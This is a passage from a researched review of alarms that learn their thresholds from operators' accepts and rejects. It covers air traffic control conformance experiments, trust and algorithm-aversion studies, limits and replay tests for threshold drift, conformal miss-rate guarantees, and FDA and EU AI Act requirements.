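The harm depends on how much staff look for danger themselves. The table assumes that staff act on every alert and that their own checks find 40% of the dangers the alarm misses. In the last column, staff feel safer because the alarm is quieter, and they find only half as many.

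| Per 100 dangers | Original threshold | Higher threshold, same checks | Higher threshold, fewer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced by the alarm | 90 | 73 | 73 |
| Found by staff during silence | 4 | 11 | 5 |
| Total found | 94 | 84 | 78 |

Moving the threshold loses ten dangers, and the change in behaviour loses about six more.

Better compliance could make up for this. Suppose false alarms had led staff to ignore 20% of the 90 true alerts at the original threshold. They would have acted on 72 and found four more dangers themselves, for a total of 76. If they ignored only 5% of true alerts at the higher threshold, they would act on 69 and find five more dangers themselves, for a total of about 75. Whether the quieter alarm is safer depends on how both compliance and reliance change, but accepts and rejects show only compliance.

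### Alarms that adapt to the operator in other ways

An alarm can also adapt to the operator's performance. In *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, Zhou and Liao (2022) propose an alarm for people who watch construction sites on camera. It would use EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to estimate how well the person was recognising hazards. If recognition was poor, the alarm would lower its threshold and issue more alerts.

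The experiment tested the sensing part of this idea. Seventy construction workers wore electrode caps while they judged 120 photographs of hazardous and safe scenes. The researchers sorted the workers into three groups by accuracy, then trained a model to recognise each worker's group from the recordings. The workers had no alarm, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to an alarm whose threshold followed their brain activity.

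Zhou and Liao cite a study by Parasuraman and colleagues (2009) that tested an adaptive aid. The aid was software that identified targets, and it switched on according to how well participants detected changes on a display. Participants with this adaptive aid had a lower workload and understood the situation better than those who had no aid or had it all the time.

Similar reasoning would apply to a collision warning fitted to a driver's reaction time. At 20 metres per second, a driver who takes half a second longer to start braking needs the warning ten metres earlier.

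None of these systems learns from accepts and rejects, and one that did could adapt in the opposite direction. If a tired operator starts to overlook hazards, Zhou and Liao's alarm would issue more alerts, whereas a system that learns from rejects would issue fewer if that operator started rejecting true alerts. The extra alerts might not help if the operator is performing badly because there are already too many alerts.

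### Can graded alarms help?

A graded alarm, which researchers often call a likelihood alarm, shows how probable the danger is, for example with a quiet tone for "possible" and a loud one for "likely". A system could then keep issuing doubtful alerts but make them less disruptive than likely ones.

The experiments that Schuler reviews found modest benefits from graded alarms. In 1988, Sorkin and colleagues compared a four-level alarm with an ordinary one while participants did a tracking task. The graded alarm helped only when tracking was difficult. The study had only six participants, but each completed roughly 8,000 trials. In a 2017 radar simulation by Fletcher and colleagues, a graded visual alarm did not make people better at telling submarines from other objects, but it did change where they looked and how readily they reported a target.

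The labels on a graded alarm need to reflect how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, an alert with a 12% chance of being true is well worth checking, but an operator who sees "12%" or "low" may dismiss it. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated a similar problem in security alerts by assuming that analysts who saw poorly calibrated confidence scores would escalate only alerts scoring at least 0.7. The simulated analysts missed more attacks at this cutoff than at 0.5. Because the researchers programmed the analysts' behaviour, the result shows the harm the higher cutoff would do, but not whether real analysts would use it.

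Their proposed display also labels alerts as highly uncertain when the estimated chance of an attack is between 45% and 55%. A safety rule escalates these alerts even if they fall below the decision threshold, but that threshold is about 9%, so the rule never changes a decision. A warning about uncertainty is most needed for alerts near 9%.

When an alarm learns its threshold, each alert grade should keep a fixed meaning. If "likely" always means at least a 50% chance of danger, operators can learn how to respond to it even while the system adjusts how many weaker alerts to show. If the system instead labels the top tenth of each week's alerts "likely", the label could mean a 60% chance of danger one week and 20% the next.

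### Does it help to tell operators how accurate the alarm is?

The effect of disclosure depends on which figure people see. Schuler reanalysed an experiment in which 60 students used two versions of the drone alarm. One group saw the alarm's overall accuracy, another saw how often it detected threats and how often it stayed silent when there were none, and a third saw the chance that an alert or a silence was correct. The third group's information was the most useful, because operators have to judge whether a given alert or silence is correct.

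With the less accurate alarm, 54% of alerts and 92% of silences were correct. In the second half of the session, students who knew these two figures trusted 85% of silences without checking. Students who knew only the overall accuracy trusted 49%, and those who knew the detection rates trusted 36%. Those who knew how often alerts and silences were correct also had the highest total score.

Schuler then gave 78 students an alarm whose alerts were right 67% of the time and whose silences were right 75% of the time. Some students saw these rates as percentages, some saw them as counts, and the rest were not told them. The informed students settled into stable behaviour sooner, but total scores did not differ significantly between groups. Feedback after every trial allowed the uninformed students to catch up. Telling operators these rates may help more on a hospital ward, where nurses rarely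 get prompt feedback on whether an alarm was right to stay silent.

Counts can be easier to use than percentages. In a 1998 study that Schuler cites, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as counts of patients.

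When an alarm has become quieter, telling staff that "alerts are now right 42% of the time, up from 15%" would be accurate but misleading, because it would encourage them to trust the alarm more without mentioning that misses have nearly tripled. A better message would be "Out of every 100 dangers, the alarm used to miss 10 and now misses about 27." The figure of 27 has to come from an audit sample or later outcomes.

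Even a clear message may have little effect. In another experiment that Schuler reviews, Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) gave people correct or incorrect statements about an aid that was right 75% of the time, then had them use it over two or four days. The statements did not change compliance or reliance. If staff rely mainly on experience, they may give little weight to a notice that the alarm now misses more dangers, because nothing has seemed to go wrong for weeks.

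## Do operators accept automation more when it is fitted to their own choices?

Conformance is how closely an automated suggestion matches what the individual operator would have done. A threshold that learns from one person's accepts and rejects should increase conformance, because the system keeps the kinds of alert that person acts on and drops the rest. The most relevant experiments come from air traffic control, where researchers gave controllers advice about keeping aircraft apart that was fitted to each individual.

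### Disguised replays of controllers' own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested an extreme case, advice that copied the controller's own choices. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first described the experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the details. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, first worked without advice in short simulations. In each one, two aircraft were on course to pass too close, and the controller could turn them or change their speed. Every traffic situation appeared four times, rotated and with new place names so that the controllers would not recognise it.

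About three weeks later, the controllers handled the same situations with what they thought was a computer's advice. In fact, half of the suggestions repeated the controller's own earlier solution, and half came from a colleague who had solved the conflict in a different but workable way. Controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, averaging 4.9 seconds compared with 5.9. But an accept was only weak evidence that a suggestion matched the controller's own solution. If half of all suggestions match, one accept raises the probability of a match from 50% to 57%, and one reject lowers it to 37%.

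Traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy situations and 57.0% in quiet ones, possibly because they had less time to evaluate suggestions when busy. A system that learned from these decisions could easily treat the higher acceptance rate in busy periods as evidence that its suggestions were better.

### Why would controllers reject their own solutions?

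Controllers rejected about a quarter of the replays of their own work. TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives 61 of 256 (23.8%), while Westin gives 64 (25%). In interviews afterwards, the controllers said they had not recognised the replays.

The researchers suggested that controllers might solve the same conflict differently from one day to the next, distrust computers, or dislike advice from anyone. The display might also have made the reasons for a suggestion hard to see. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) tested these ideas with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

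Each controller solved the same conflict four times, as a test of consistency. How consistent they appeared depended on what counted as the same solution. Only three controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right. Eleven were consistent in a broader sense, since seven always steered the aircraft they chose behind the other one and four always steered it in front. Most of the controllers would therefore look erratic to a system that recorded which aircraft turned and in which direction, but predictable to one that recorded whether it passed behind or in front. Designers of an alarm that learns from rejected alerts face a similar choice about which features of an alert to record.

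The test of whether controllers distrust automation was inconclusive. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, which the researchers attributed sometimes to a person and sometimes to a computer. Two said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. In questionnaires, controllers rated the "human" advice as safer and closer to their own way of working, although the solutions were the same.

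The nine trainees tried two displays. They found the one that gave a fuller picture of the conflict easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. They accepted 14 of 18 suggestions that matched their own style and 12 of 18 that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Inconsistency has the most support of the proposed explanations, but it may not account for every rejection. Some of the supposed replays in the first experiment were averages of a controller's earlier solutions, so they may have matched that controller less well than intended.

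### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, used machine learning to produce some of its advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested the advice on 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and excluded two whose data were faulty. Each controller received three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed their own earlier solutions, group advice came from a model trained on many controllers' solutions, and optimised advice came from an algorithm that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

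The advice also came with three levels of explanation. The first showed only the proposed heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added text that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Controllers worked through every combination in two traffic situations, A and B, and rated how much they agreed with each suggestion.

| Simulation and situation | Which advice got higher agreement ratings? |
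|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised, compared with personal and group |
| Italy, B | No overall difference |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised, compared with group |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, compared with optimised |

Personal advice did well in both Swedish situations, while optimised advice did best in one of the Italian ones. Differences in the optimised advice between the two countries may partly explain this. In Italy it came about 20 seconds into the situation, with a target separation of 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles between aircraft. In Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds, and the target was about 10.5 nautical miles, which was wider than in most controllers' personal models.

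Explanation had no significant main effect. If anything, controllers responded less positively as explanations became more detailed. Westin and colleagues suggest that seeing the intended distance helped controllers notice that it differed from the one they preferred. Controllers whose usual distance was close to the optimised one tended to respond better to the optimised advice. This pattern is only suggestive, because each group had seven or nine people and the researchers made many comparisons. It is still a reason not to judge an explanation by acceptance alone, since a good explanation should also help people reject unsuitable advice.

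### Why the researchers built the personal models by hand

The original plan was to train a neural network on each controller's solutions. From an image of the conflict, the network would predict the controller's response as one of 16 ranges of heading change. Each controller had solved six situations six times, which gave 36 examples, or just over two per range on average. The personal networks were too unstable to use.

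The researchers instead looked for patterns in each controller's six solutions to a situation and wrote a personal model from any they found. A few controllers were very consistent, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction, and how far apart they kept the two aircraft. Six solutions are limited evidence even for a consistent controller. With the uniform prior used earlier for counting accepts, someone who turned the same aircraft all six times might still do so only 65% of the time in the long run. The group network had 720 examples in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, enough to work adequately.

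Personal advice may therefore have done poorly in Italy because the models were inaccurate, rather than because controllers cared little about conformance. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), the MAHALO team recommends collecting much more data from each person over a longer period. For an alarm, the longer period would also give the person's habits more time to change.

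### How far do these results apply to alarms?

Both projects tested advice on how to resolve a conflict, not decisions about whether to warn of one. A controller who rejects a suggested turn still knows that two aircraft are on converging paths, but an operator whose alarm has suppressed an alert may not know about the danger. Conflicts also often have several good solutions, so advice can follow a controller's preference with little loss of safety, whereas a drug allergy alert concerns a fact that doesn't depend on the doctor's preference.

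MUFASA played back stored solutions, and MAHALO's personal models stayed the same throughout the main experiment, so neither system learned from accept and reject clicks. The results somewhat support the idea that people accept more suggestions when these resemble their own work, but they cannot show what happens when each response changes the next suggestion.

### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

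Operators of a learning alarm also have to give it feedback, and doing so could affect their trust in it. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) tested this with 153 online participants and a simulated face detector. Participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs on which the detector had supposedly drawn a box around every face. Some participants corrected the boxes and were told that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds. The others only marked each result as correct or incorrect, and were told that their answers would go to the researchers.

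Participants who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over the three rounds. The researchers think this is because fixing an error takes time and makes the error more memorable.

The comparison group's task, marking results as correct or incorrect, most resembles accepting and rejecting alerts. The experiment therefore suggests that laborious corrections reduce trust, but it provides little evidence about single clicks. It also did not show whether the corrections or the belief that the system was learning caused the difference.

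In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) added groups to the face experiment to separate the effect of making corrections from the effect of believing that the system learned. That belief made no significant difference to any measure. Participants who corrected boxes perceived a greater decline in the system than those who only clicked, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. The paper's abstract also reports lower trust among those who made corrections, but in this comparison of 107 people the differences in trust and estimated accuracy were not statistically significant.

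Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 participants, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. One group gave no feedback, a second corrected the classification and rated the words the software had based it on, and a third did the same and also chose better words. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the software or their estimates of its accuracy. All three came to think the software was improving, though it wasn't.

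The researchers attribute the different results to the tasks, since whether a face is in the box is a matter of fact, while people can reasonably disagree about which words matter most. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the material and the amount of reading. Some alerts depend on facts, such as whether a patient has already had a vaccine, and others depend partly on judgement, such as whether a small risk deserves an interruption. On this evidence, asking operators for a quick accept or reject is unlikely to damage their trust much, and telling them that the alarm learns from them is unlikely to raise it much.

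### Does control make people use an algorithm more?

Being able to change an algorithm's output has a larger and more reliable effect. In the first experiment in Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), 288 people predicted how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model that was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to take its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts.

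People who could make adjustments also predicted more accurately, mainly because more of them used the model. Those allowed to adjust the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only 4.7 on average. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who forecast hourly bicycle rentals. Among those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who could not. Showing people how the model worked had a smaller effect, which was not significant.

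A learning alarm lets operators override the current alert and, by doing so, influence later ones. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, another replication, suggests that the first kind of control matters more. People used an algorithm more when they could change its results, but letting them influence its design had only a limited effect. An ordinary alarm with a fixed threshold already lets operators override its alerts, so learning from those overrides may add little to acceptance. Learning may even reduce operators' control, because they cannot override an alert they never see.

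### Does agreement make an alarm worse at catching mistakes?

An alarm is most useful when it warns of something the operator has overlooked. If it learns to agree with the operator, it may lose some of these alerts. The extra dangers that an operator acts on because of the alarm are

$$m \times d \times q,$$

where $m$ is the number of dangers the operator would miss alone, $d$ is the share of those that the alarm detects, and $q$ is the share of those alerts that the operator accepts. Greater conformance may raise $q$ but lower $d$.

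Suppose an operator working alone misses 20 of 100 dangers. The table compares two alarms that each detect 80 of the 100. One tends to miss the same dangers as the operator, while the other's misses are unrelated to the operator's. The table uses acceptance rates from MUFASA for illustration.

| | Misses similar to the operator's | Misses unrelated to the operator's |
|---|---|---|
| Detected among the operator's 20 misses | 4 | 16 |
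| Share of these alerts accepted | 75% | 57% |
| Extra dangers acted on | 3 | 9 |

Operators accept more of the first alarm's alerts, but the second prevents three times as many misses. The second would still prevent more misses unless operators accepted fewer than 19% of its alerts about these dangers. Acceptance could fall that low, because people may be especially sceptical of a warning about something they have just judged safe.

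*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines (2022)* hypothesizes that, when aids are equally accurate, people are more likely to take advice that contradicts their own judgment from an aid whose errors resemble human ones. It also proposes that an aid with different errors has more influence overall because it disagrees with people more often.

Some evidence suggests that higher acceptance can come with worse decisions. In an online experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) found that the chance to monitor and adjust recommendations raised the preference for an algorithm over an equally accurate person by seven percentage points. However, participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were least accurate, and the final decisions became less accurate. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop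 process*) found that incorrect algorithmic support affected people's judgements of defendants in simulated cases. Both experiments show that people can fail to correct a system, but neither varied how closely the algorithm resembled its user, so they do not show that conformance makes people worse at correcting it.

On the other side, there is evidence that an aid's benefit depends on people being willing to use it. In the school test experiment, people who could adjust the model predicted better because they were more willing to use it. In the bicycle experiment, 68 people forecast more accurately than the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions, so some users could improve on them. The 2020 paper by Honeycutt and colleagues cites a case in which train operators switched off alarms they distrusted and accidents increased.

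MUFASA cannot settle the question because every suggestion was safe. The instructions told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Accepting a colleague's solution or their own therefore carried no risk of a collision, and the experiment did not test whether they would catch unsafe advice.

Westin and colleagues acknowledge that automation fitted to a person may reproduce that person's errors. They propose starting with high conformance while operators get used to the system, then gradually moving its advice towards better solutions. An alarm could similarly start near the threshold its operators prefer and move towards the one that the consequences of misses and false alarms justify. None of these studies tested such a transition, and operators who trusted the alarm because it matched their judgement might object when it no longer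 did.

Cocchioni and colleagues favour personalisation but advise against making imitation of the controller the main aim. They recommend judging a personalised system by its performance, however consistent the controller's preferences are, and suggest personalising the preferred distance between aircraft. The nearest equivalents for an alarm are probably the timing and presentation of alerts, which can follow an operator's preferences without removing warnings about dangers the operator tends to overlook.

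## What limits can keep a learned threshold safe, and what do regulators require?

### Alerts that no click can remove

The simplest limit is a list of alert types that the system must always show, however often operators reject them. At one hospital, prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening allergies. A system that learned from those overrides would soon stop showing the alerts unless they were on the list. Rare alerts about severe harm belong on the list too, because they produce too few responses for the system to learn from.

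The list means some more interruptions for staff. If 20 of a ward's 100 weekly alerts are on it and the system suppresses half of the others, staff see 60 alerts instead of the 50 they would see without the list. Departments will also push to add their own alerts, and putting every alert on the list would turn learning off. The list doesn't change how people respond to alerts either, so prescribers may go on overriding nearly every allergy warning.

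### Limits on how far and how fast the threshold moves

For all other alerts, a designer can keep the threshold within a fixed range. Similarly, in Microsoft's unused feedback feature, analysts' requests can at most halve or double a component's points. The table applies that factor of two to the example detector from earlier sections (10,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous). The starting threshold is 1%, which is appropriate when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

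| Threshold | Dangers caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (lower limit) | 96 | 1,093 |
| 1% (start) | 93 | 710 |
| 2% (upper limit) | 89 | 438 |
| 10% (possible without a limit) | 74 | 111 |

However misleading operators' responses are, the range limits the loss to about four dangers in 100. But it also stops the system from following a large, real change. If the danger became a quarter as common and nobody corrected the risk scores, the scores would all be about four times too high. The right threshold would then be about 4%, and staff would get needless alerts until someone moved the limits.

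A speed limit gives people time to notice a problem. If the threshold can rise by at most 5% of its current value each week, two weeks of hurried rejects raise it from 1% to 1.1%, and the example detector then misses about one more danger in every 200. At that rate, the threshold takes 14 weeks to double. But a speed limit alone does not stop slow drift, because 5% a week compounds to a 12.6-fold rise in a year, so the threshold needs both limits.

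It makes sense to set a higher speed limit for lowering the threshold than for raising it, because extra misses are harder to notice than extra false alarms.

### Tests on known dangers, and a way back

Replaying a file of past dangers can reveal drift, and it can also test a new threshold before it takes effect. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test like this at a large internet company, where language models propose changes to the alert rules for cloud systems, such as raising the threshold for a processor-use alert from 40% to 60%. Software replays past alerts under each proposed rule, and the proposal passes only if it keeps every critical alert and less than 5% of the remaining alerts are noise. If a proposal fails, the models revise it, up to 30 times.

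Thirty attempts against the same history make the test easier to pass by luck. The final threshold may sit just below the weakest critical alert on file and miss a slightly weaker one next month. The labels may also be wrong, because the company's own noise filter sorts the alerts into critical and noise. If the filter mistakes a real danger for noise, the replay won't count it as lost.

The size of the file also matters. For the example detector, raising the threshold from 1% to 2% loses 3.9 dangers in 100. A file of 20 known dangers has a 45% chance of showing no loss at all. A file of 300 would almost certainly reveal the loss, but a rule against losing even one danger would then block nearly all increases, including about three-quarters of attempts to go from 1% to 1.1%. The zero-loss rule is better reserved for the protected alert types, with an agreed acceptable loss for the others.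 Lukina (2023) points out in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that safety monitors in general may not recognise anything beyond their specification, and a replay of past dangers has the same limit.

If a bad change gets through, the system needs to be able to return to an earlier threshold. It must also discard the operator responses that caused the change, or it will learn the same threshold again. Staff should then review the cases that the bad threshold suppressed and the earlier one would have flagged. If the example threshold spent one batch of 10,000 cases at 2% instead of 1%, they would have to recheck about 276 cases to find four dangers, perhaps too late for some of them. The earlier threshold may also be no better than the new one if the patients or the network have changed.

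### Can a guarantee on missed dangers hold?

None of these limits on the threshold guarantees a particular miss rate. Conformal methods can, but the guarantee requires conditions that an alarm learning from operators' accept and reject decisions does not meet.

The basic version needs $n$ past dangers that someone confirmed, including any that the alarm missed. Sort them by risk score, pick a number $k$, and issue an alert for every case that scores at least as high as the $k$th-lowest. If the next danger comes from the same mix as the past ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions among them. Ignoring ties,

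$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 99 past dangers and $k=5$, the alarm misses 5% of dangers on average. The calculation works even if the scores are uncalibrated or don't follow a bell curve, but it requires enough past dangers. A hospital with 20 on record cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/21, or 4.8%, unless it issues an alert for every case. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% requires 999 past dangers.

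The formula does not limit false alarms. Cutting the example detector's miss rate from 10% to 5% doubles its false alarms, from 495 to 990. The 5% is also an average over the samples of past dangers that the hospital might have collected. With a sample of 99 dangers, there is about a 9% chance that the chosen threshold will miss more than 8% of future dangers. The 5% is an average over all patients too, so the alarm could miss 20% of dangers on a ward that has a tenth of them, as long as it missed about 3% elsewhere.

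Operators can break the guarantee because their responses determine which dangers are recorded. Suppose the example detector starts out catching 90 of 100 dangers, and each month the system recalibrates on that month's accepted alerts. Even if operators accept every true alert, the record leaves out the ten dangers that the alarm missed. A threshold set to miss 5% of recorded dangers therefore catches only 86 of the 100. After ten months it catches 54, although the calculated miss rate was 5% every time.

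A change in operators' behaviour makes this worse. If tired staff accept only the higher-scoring half of the true alerts, a single recalibration lowers the catch from 90 to 43. Past scores also become a poor guide if staff start treating the typical cases before an alarm would sound, because the remaining dangers are less typical.

Adaptive conformal inference can follow such changes, but it needs confirmed dangers as feedback, and these have to come from an audit sample or later outcomes rather than operators' clicks. Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover whether staff respond to the alarm. If the alarm announces 95 of 100 dangers and staff act on 60% of those, they act on 57.

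### Should people approve each change?

People may take weeks to make an adjustment that an automatic system can make within minutes, but they can catch mistakes that the tests were not built to find. At the internet company, engineers made the final decision on every proposal and rejected most threshold changes, even though these had passed the replay.

| Service | Threshold changes proposed | Accepted |
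|---|---|---|
| Games | 80 | 20 |
| Office software | 60 | 14 |
| Media | 100 | 25 |
| Education | 70 | 17 |
| Total | 310 | 76 (25%) |

The engineers accepted 81% of proposals to remove duplicate rules, so they were not refusing everything. Yu and colleagues suggest that a threshold change is more likely to be too general. That is plausible, but they do not report whether the rejected changes would have hidden real failures, or whether the accepted ones did. The proposals were also based on patterns in the alerts, not on engineers' decisions to accept or reject individual alerts.

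Reviewing the four services' 1,174 proposals of all kinds for approval would take about 196 hours at ten minutes each. Nobody could approve every change if the threshold moved with each click, because the example detector would require 585 decisions per 10,000 cases. The system would instead have to collect responses and occasionally propose a change, along with its expected effect on misses and false alarms.

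UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, offers an example of a careful manual change to an alarm threshold. Its monitors sounded when a patient's blood oxygen fell below 92%, producing an average of 58 of these alarms per patient per day. In Becker's Hospital Review, UCSF executive Wendy Horton describes how a clinical team considered lowering the limit to 88%. In 70% of alarms the patient's oxygen never fell that far, and half resolved within 30 seconds. Waiting for 88% would delay detection by 11 seconds.

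The team first tried the new limit on two units and tracked patient harm and calls for urgent help as they happened. Staff also checked charts by hand to make sure doctors' orders used the new limit. Alarms fell by 70%, which would leave about 17 per patient per day. Horton does not yet report whether patients did better or worse. A single figure for the delay also does not show how much longer it was for some patients. UCSF is nevertheless extending the change to other units.

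The team could study the lower limit before using it because the monitors record oxygen levels whether or not an alarm sounds. They could not have gotten the 11-second figure from nurses' clicks, which would have shown only that nurses dismissed a lot of alarms.

A hospital could combine the two approaches by letting the system lower a threshold automatically, within limits, but requiring approval to raise it. None of the studies here tested this arrangement.

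### A framework for releasing updated medical models

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) sets out written rules for approving retrained medical models. The rules separately assess whether a new model is fit for release and whether the model already in use is still safe. Software either approves the new model, approves it with closer monitoring ("conditional approval"), sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. It can raise an alarm about the current model at the same time.

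The main test uses a fixed set of patients that the software never uses for training. In a demonstration with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, this set had 4,067 patients. The software rejected any model with a sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases caught) below 0.65. It sent models to clinicians if their sensitivity was below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the original model's 0.723. It also compared new patients' data with the old data and scored the difference, or drift, from 0 to 1.

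| New data | New model's sensitivity | Decision on the new model | Alarm about the current model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More patients from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | Approve | No |
| Patients from another hospital | 0.809 | Conditional approval | No |
| Other-hospital records mixed into the training data | 0.702 | Clinical review | No |
| 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | Approve | Yes |
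| 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | Reject | Yes |

The fourth row is odd because the software approved a model that caught fewer dangers than the one it had just sent to clinicians for review. A simpler version of the rules would have sent this model for review too, but the full version also considered the alarm about the current model and approved the replacement. Replacing a failing model with a slightly weak one may be sensible, but a hospital that adopts the framework should make that choice knowingly.

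In the last row, the new model is unsafe and the current one is also failing, so rollback would not help. Afdideh and colleagues say this calls for escalation to regulators.

Most of these cases were built to trigger particular decisions, so the table shows that the rules work as written. A better test of the drift score compared real patients from two hospitals. In batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital scored higher than every batch from the first, but none reached the warning level. With 200 patients per batch, 11% of the second hospital's batches reached it, and with 500, all of them did. None of the 100 same-hospital batches triggered a false warning, though the true false-warning rate could still be up to about 3%.

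A second demonstration, with software that outlines brain tumours on scans, shows how small drops in performance could add up if each new model is compared only with the last one released. The software rejected any model that scored worse than the last release. The best release scored 0.742, and the next five models scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, so all five were rejected. If the software had tolerated a drop of slightly more than 0.019, it would have approved the first of these and used it as the new standard. The other four would then have passed in turn, for a total drop of 0.044. Comparing every model with a fixed reference limits the total drop, just as a fixed range limits how far a threshold can move.

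The framework does not learn from operators' accept and reject decisions, and it assumes that experts have labelled the new data reliably. Its drift score detects changes in patients' measurements, so it would not change if those measurements stayed the same but tired nurses began rejecting true alerts. The framework's most useful idea for a learning alarm is the fixed test set, provided its labels do not come from operators' decisions to accept or reject alerts.

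### What American rules require

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission in advance. A law passed in December 2022 provides for such plans, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what to put in one for software that uses AI. The guidance is not binding. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends the same three parts:

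- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each must meet
- an assessment of benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

The FDA's 2024 text explicitly covers changes that software makes automatically ("continuous learning"), so a threshold that moves with each click could fall under a plan. But the plan has to describe specific changes and how the maker will test them, and nobody knows in advance where the clicks will move the threshold. The maker could describe the update rule and the permitted range, and test the alarm across that range before release. It is unclear whether the FDA would then treat each small move as a tested change or want a check every time. The scope also refers to changes to "the AI model", so it may not cover a threshold that moves while the model that computes the scores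 stays the same.

Under other recommendations, operators' accept and reject decisions would not be enough on their own to validate a threshold. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites, so one ward's decisions could not validate that ward's threshold. The device must also stay safe for all the patient groups it serves, which would be hard to show for hundreds of personal thresholds.

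The 2022 law also contains a safeguard against slow decline. A company can get a new device cleared by comparing it with one already on the market. If that older device has changed under a plan, the company must use the version from before the changes.

Makers of medical AI generally lock their products after authorisation, according to Afdideh and colleagues, who count more than 1,500 such devices as of June 2026. A review they cite, of 943 reports of harm or malfunction in the FDA's database, found that gradual changes in a model's data or accuracy don't qualify as reportable events. A threshold that drifted for a year might therefore never appear in the database.

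US law excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a medical device, so these rules may not cover some prescribing alerts.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 addresses learning systems more directly, but the relevant duties do not apply yet. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. This includes being able to monitor it for unexpected performance, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning in use to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers must also take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain.

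These duties were to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. The National Law Review gives critical infrastructure as an example of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second.

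The feedback loops described in Article 15 closely resemble the one that makes a learned threshold drift. But a suppressed alert is an unusual kind of output, and "as far as possible" sets no specific limit on missed alerts. Article 14 has a similar gap, because an operator cannot reverse a suppression they never see. Its duty to make monitoring possible might require a record of suppressed alerts, although the article does not mention one.

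The 2026 regulation also makes it less clear which alarms count as safety components. It defines these partly by their purpose, which is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The preamble excludes software intended solely to assist users or improve efficiency, so a company could argue that a filter for unwanted alerts only assists users. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people, which would seem to cover a filter that hides true warnings.

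Several sectors get separate treatment:

- **Medical devices.** The European Commission (2025) has proposed revising medical device law. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) reports that this would move such devices to the part of the Act's product list where few of its provisions apply directly, and Articles 14 and 15 are not among them. The UK Government's *COM 2025 1023 EU MDR EU IVDR Explanatory Memorandum* expects adoption in the second quarter of 2027, before the articles would take effect for devices.
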